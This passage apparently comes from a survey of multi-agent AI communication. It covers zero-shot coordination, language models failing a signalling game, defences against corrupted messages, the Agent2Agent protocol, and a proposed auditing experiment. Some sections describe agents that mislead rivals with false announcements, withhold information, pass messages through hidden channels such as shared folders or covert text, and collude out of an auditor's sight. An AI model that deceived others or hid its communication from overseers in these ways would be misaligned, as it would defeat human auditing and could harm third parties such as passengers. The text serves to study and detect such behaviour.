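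Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. But the self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. A good cross-play score among agents from one laboratory is therefore weak evidence that they will work well with people.

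### Conventions that survive relabelling

Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. One Hanabi agent learned to give a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't change this convention, and a partner who doesn't know it will still misread the hint.

Agents may also have to choose between equally good solutions that aren't relabellings of each other. Suppose two agents can each go to a bridge, a tower or a station. They earn 0.9 if both choose the bridge or both choose the tower, 0.1 if one chooses the tower and the other the station, and nothing otherwise. The bridge and the tower are not interchangeable, because only the tower earns anything when the other agent is at the station. Other-Play therefore accepts either meeting place, and agents from separate training runs may choose different ones. Treutlein, Dennis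 and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show that this makes Other-Play suboptimal. They prove that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but conclude that the formal problem doesn't capture the aim of zero-shot coordination, which was to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

Different makers would also write different code for the same method. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by training 22 versions of Other-Play, which differed in details such as network type and learning rate schedule. They trained each version eight times and discarded 11 that did poorly in self-play. Agents from the remaining 11 scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from another.

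This is encouraging because testing one implementation with several random seeds may be enough for this method. But one research group wrote all the versions for one environment, and every agent used Other-Play. The discarded versions also matter more in an open deployment, such as on public roads, where nobody can remove a rival company's weak agents.

### Drawings that strangers understand

Messages can also become easier for strangers to understand when agents train with many partners. Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, trained groups of agents to communicate by drawing. A sender sees a picture and draws a few straight lines, and a receiver uses the drawing to pick a picture of the same kind from ten candidates. Sixteen groups trained separately, and Kim then paired senders from one group with receivers from another:

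| Pictures | Group size | Success with strangers | Success within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 22.9% | 95% |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 89.8% | 95% |
| Photographs of objects | 1 | 15.7% | 60% |
| Photographs of objects | 64 | 46.0% | 60% |

Training stopped when a group reached the success rate in the last column, and guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time. In large groups, a sender can't rely on one receiver's habits, and its drawings came to look more like the picture. Agents whose drawings looked more like the picture did better with agents they hadn't trained with. Groups needed multiple senders and multiple receivers, since success rose much more slowly when many senders shared one receiver or many receivers shared one sender.

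Hu and colleagues had also trained a population of agents on Hanabi, but this did not produce good cross-play. A plausible reason for the difference is that a drawing can resemble what it stands for, while a colour hint can't resemble "play your fifth card". Names of options are closer to the colour hint. Kim's groups also used the same networks and training code, so they were unfamiliar with each other only in that they had trained separately. The drawings remained highly abstract to humans, so an auditor may still be unable to read a code that separately trained agents understand.

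Ordinary language offers another shared starting point. Toquebiau and colleagues argue that codes merely guided by language remain specialised to the setting where agents learned them. But their own language-trained agents all learn from descriptions that follow the same rules for a given task. They couldn't understand agents from a company whose training descriptions gave positions by street name instead of compass direction.

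### Language models that disagree about a light

In Hayler and colleagues' game, language models often failed to coordinate despite sharing a great deal of vocabulary. Gemini 3 Pro assigned the meaning "cat" to a switched-on light, while GPT-5.2 assigned it "dog". Each model described its own choice as the usual or natural one. An auditor would find either explanation reasonable on its own and would need to compare the two to find the fault.

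Some smaller models did better. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think usually removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Capability therefore poorly predicts whether a model will account for the lack of an agreed code.

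Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy worsened the results. With this instruction, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent, and otherwise switched the light on for both animals, which gave its partner no information.

Wording can help agents coordinate when it suggests one obvious answer. In another game, models that wrote complete strategies as computer code almost always matched A with 1 and C with 2, and earned nearly the maximum when playing with strangers. But alphabetical order is fragile because translation can change it. In German, for example, "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

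Hayler and colleagues propose that every maker give its agents the same short set of written principles. The main one is to avoid any signal whose meaning could be swapped for an equally good alternative. With these principles, models playing the cat and dog game consistently removed the wall and earned 5. Failures became less common in six of nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The principles helped much less when models wrote complete strategies as code. They could also make agents too cautious. Agents that had the chance to establish a signaling code during the game kept choosing the safe action instead.

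An auditor could test whether a team relies on an arbitrary code by swapping the meanings of two signals in copies of its agents. The team relies on such a code if it performs as well as before when every agent uses the swapped meanings, but badly when only one does. The makers would then have to publish the code before agents trained separately could use it.

### When an agent gains by misleading others

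So far the agents have shared a goal and failed only to understand each other. Taxis from rival companies have *mixed motives*, because each gains from avoiding wasted trips but also competes for the better fares. Announcing "heading for Blue" can then help a taxi keep rivals away, whether or not the announcement is true.

Suppose a passenger at Blue is worth 10 and one at Red is worth 6. Taxi A heads for Blue 30 per cent of the time, and whenever it does, it gets there first. Without messages, its rival, taxi B, can expect $0.7 \times 10 = 7$ from going to Blue, so it goes there. If A announces its plans honestly, B can go to Red when Blue is taken and earn $0.3 \times 6 + 0.7 \times 10 = 8.8$ on average. A's messages are therefore worth 1.8 to B.

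A can also announce Blue when it is going elsewhere, so that B leaves the passenger for A's next trip. Let $f$ be the share of these other trips on which A does so. When B receives "heading for Blue", the probability that it is true is

$$q = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7f}$$

B earns 6 by going to Red and $10(1-q)$ by going to Blue, so it should act on the announcement as long as $q$ is above 0.4:

| False announcements on other trips, $f$ | Announcements of Blue that are true | B's best response | B's average earnings |
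|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Go to Red | 8.80 |
| 30% | 59% | Go to Red | 7.96 |
| 60% | 42% | Go to Red | 7.12 |
| 80% | 35% | Ignore it and go to Blue | 7.00 |

In the third row, most announcements of Blue are false, but B still does best by acting on every one. The taxis would pass tests of both signalling and listening, because A's messages still depend on its plans and change B's behaviour. To detect the false announcements, an auditor would have to compare what A announces with what it later does.

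Even that comparison can't establish intent. If A announces Blue and turns towards Red one step later, it may have lied or may have found a better fare. Han and colleagues' penalty for changing course doesn't prevent such lies, because each company sets the penalty for its own taxis and could set it to zero. The auditor could replay the same scene twice, once with B receiving A's messages and once with A knowing that B can't receive them. If A announces Blue and then abandons it much more often when B receives the messages, the announcements probably serve to mislead. This test requires access to A's software, which its maker may refuse.

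Withholding information is harder to detect than lying because it leaves no false message in the log. A taxi that sees two passengers and can carry only one might not report the other, so that it can return for them later. The prey in Singh and colleagues' game learned to stay silent when messages could only help the predators. To show that a taxi withheld something, an auditor needs a record of what the taxi saw. The taxi's maker could still say that it stayed silent because of the message cost, so the auditor would also have to check whether it stays silent when the same cost applies but no rival is present.

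### Defending against corrupted messages

An attacker may also change honest agents' messages on the way, or a broken sensor may fill them with errors. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, propose a defence that limits the damage without having to identify the bad messages. An agent with $N-1$ incoming messages does the following:

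1. During training, it learns to act on a random selection of $k$ messages.
2. After training, it works out what it would do for every possible selection of $k$ messages.
3. If it chooses among separate actions, it takes the one with the most votes. If its action is a number, such as a speed, it takes the median.

The defence assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half of the messages. In one test, each of nine agents received eight messages, which form 28 possible pairs, and each pair cast one vote for an action. If two messages are corrupt, 15 pairs contain only honest messages and 13 contain at least one corrupt message. An action with at least 14 votes must then have the support of at least one fully honest pair.

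The guarantee is only that the chosen action is one the agent might have taken on honest messages, provided the winning action has enough votes. Under that condition, an attack can still reduce the agent's total reward, but not below the worst it could have earned from honest selections. For numerical actions, the median stays within the range that honest selections suggest. Sun and colleagues give the example of choosing 45 miles per hour when honest messages suggest 40 or 50. But if honest messages suggest steering left or right around an obstacle, a middle value could steer the agent straight into it.

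In two simulated tasks, collecting food and managing stock, one or two corrupt messages hardly affected agents with this defence, even when the attacker had learned which messages did the most damage. Undefended agents lost much of their reward and sometimes did worse than agents that never communicated. The results average five training runs. Most tests used fixed messages, such as each agent's observations, but a smaller test in image recognition used learned messages. Wittner lists robustness under realistic communication conditions among the main gaps in the field.

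The defence suits facts that several agents can report. If only one of eight senders sees that a road is blocked, its message appears in 7 of the 28 selections, and the other 21 can outvote it. A gate that sends only unusual information makes this more likely. The defence suits announced options even less, because only taxi A knows what it plans to do. If an attacker changes A's "Blue" to "Red", the other taxis' messages may contain nothing that could correct it.

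The limit of half the messages is also harder to justify in an open deployment. A company that runs five of the nine taxis at a station can supply more than half of the messages that a rival's taxi receives. Those five taxis should not be counted as independent sources, so the auditor would need to know who controls each taxi and treat those with the same owner as a group that may fail or mislead together.

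### What a message standard records

A common format at least lets agents from different makers exchange messages that an auditor can store and compare. Agent2Agent, an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025 and the Linux Foundation now hosts, is a current example. Its specification covers three kinds of record that matter for an audit:

- *Identity.* Each agent publishes an Agent Card with its name, provider, version, skills and the login methods it accepts. The provider can sign the card digitally.
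- *Task state.* Each task has an identifier and a state, such as submitted, working, input required, completed, failed, canceled or rejected.
- *Content.* Messages and results can contain text, files or structured data, and identifiers link them to a task and a wider conversation.

With these records, an auditor can tell which agent sent a request, what it asked for and how the other agent reported the outcome. If both companies keep their logs, the auditor can also compare the two copies and look for missing entries. The protocol can't force either company to hand over its copy.

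A valid signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show whether the agent has the listed skills, or whether its maker has changed the model without updating the version number. The protocol is designed to let agents work together without revealing their internal plans, memory or tools. An auditor therefore may not know whether an agent that reports "completed" did the work, or whether it intended to follow a plan it announced. Two agents using the same standard format may also interpret a phrase such as "the north side" differently.

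Task states resemble options because both divide long activities into parts with a beginning and an end. But a task is a piece of work that one agent does for another, while an option is a way of choosing actions:

| | Option | Agent2Agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent chooses it where its start set allows | Another agent makes a request |
| While it runs | Its internal policy chooses each action | The state may stay at "working", and the method is private |
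| Pause | It continues or ends | It can wait for more input or authorisation |
| End | Its termination rule gives a probability in each state | The agent doing the work reports a final state |
| Afterwards | The agent can use it again | Further work needs a new task |

Suppose a customer's agent asks a taxi to carry a passenger from Blue to Red. The taxi might report "working" for 15 steps while it fetches the passenger, changes its route twice and makes the delivery. Its options begin and end several times, but the task state doesn't change. An auditor therefore can't use task states to check whether a taxi sends messages only between options. The taxi would also have to report its options, for instance as structured data in its messages, and its maker would have to publish what each one means.

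### Messages outside the approved channel

A complete log of one channel can still miss most of the communication between agents. Agents that are meant to be isolated from each other could use a folder they can all write to as a message board, and an auditor who checked only the approved channels would not find those messages. Agents can also hide meaning in ordinary text, so people may not understand everything a message conveys even if they can read it.

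An auditor would have to examine everything that one agent can change and another can read, including shared files, databases and the timing of requests. If two agents remain coordinated after the auditor blocks the approved channel, they may have another channel, or they may only be responding to the same events. To find out which, the auditor should block the suspected channel too and see whether coordination falls.

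*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) groups the wider risks into three types of failure: *miscoordination* between agents with compatible goals, *conflict* between agents with different goals, and *collusion*, in which agents cooperate when they shouldn't. The taxis that misread each other's symbols are an example of miscoordination, and the taxi that falsely claims Blue is an example of conflict. Two rival companies' taxis would be colluding if they secretly divided up the stations to keep fares high.

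Good coordination is not enough to show success, because agents can also coordinate to collude. The colluding taxis could follow every plan they announce, understand each other perfectly and rarely waste a trip. They would pass a test of commitment and do well in cross-play, while passengers paid more. An auditor therefore also has to measure how the agents affect people outside the team, for example through fares and waiting times.

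### The missing experiment

None of these studies audits option-based messages in a population whose members change, so it remains untested whether options make communication easier to audit among agents that did not train together. Han and colleagues measured how well agents kept to announced options, but their agents trained together. Hu and colleagues paired agents that had not trained together, but those agents had no options to announce. Sun and colleagues corrupted messages that were mostly observations.

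Han and colleagues' taxi task would be a convenient place to start, because its landmarks give options visible end points. An experiment could go like this:

1. Several independent groups build taxis from the same written description. Each group builds one version that announces named options, one that announces learned options by number, and one that uses a gate at every step with no options. All versions get the same message budget.
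2. The taxis first share one reward. In a second set of runs, each earns its own fares.
3. Every 50 episodes, a new taxi replaces one of the old ones. Some of the remaining taxis keep training, and the others stay fixed.
4. The researchers plant known faults: false announcements, messages in the middle of an option, symbols that change meaning after an update, and a hidden second channel.
5. Auditors who don't know where the faults are try to find them, first from public messages and movements, then with one company's internal logs, and finally with everybody's.

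The main result would be the share of planted faults that auditors find at a fixed rate of false alarms, such as one in 20 clean episodes. The researchers should also record how much reward the taxis earn and how many episodes the auditors need after each replacement to find faults as well as they did before it. Otherwise, a version that hardly communicates could look safe only because it leaves little to check.

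A moderately sized experiment would be enough. About 90 faults per version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between finding 50 per cent and 70 per cent of faults, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Three versions under two reward schemes would need roughly 540 planted faults of each type, plus clean episodes to measure false alarms. Faults within one population aren't fully independent, so the researchers should spread them over many populations and account for the dependence in the analysis.

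Comparing the three versions would separate the effect of options from the effect of their names. If named options helped auditors find more faults but numbered ones did not, the names and visible goals would explain the improvement. If both did better than the gate, the regular timing of messages would be a more likely explanation. An advantage that appeared only when auditors had every company's logs would be of little use in an open deployment, where auditors usually wouldn't have them all.
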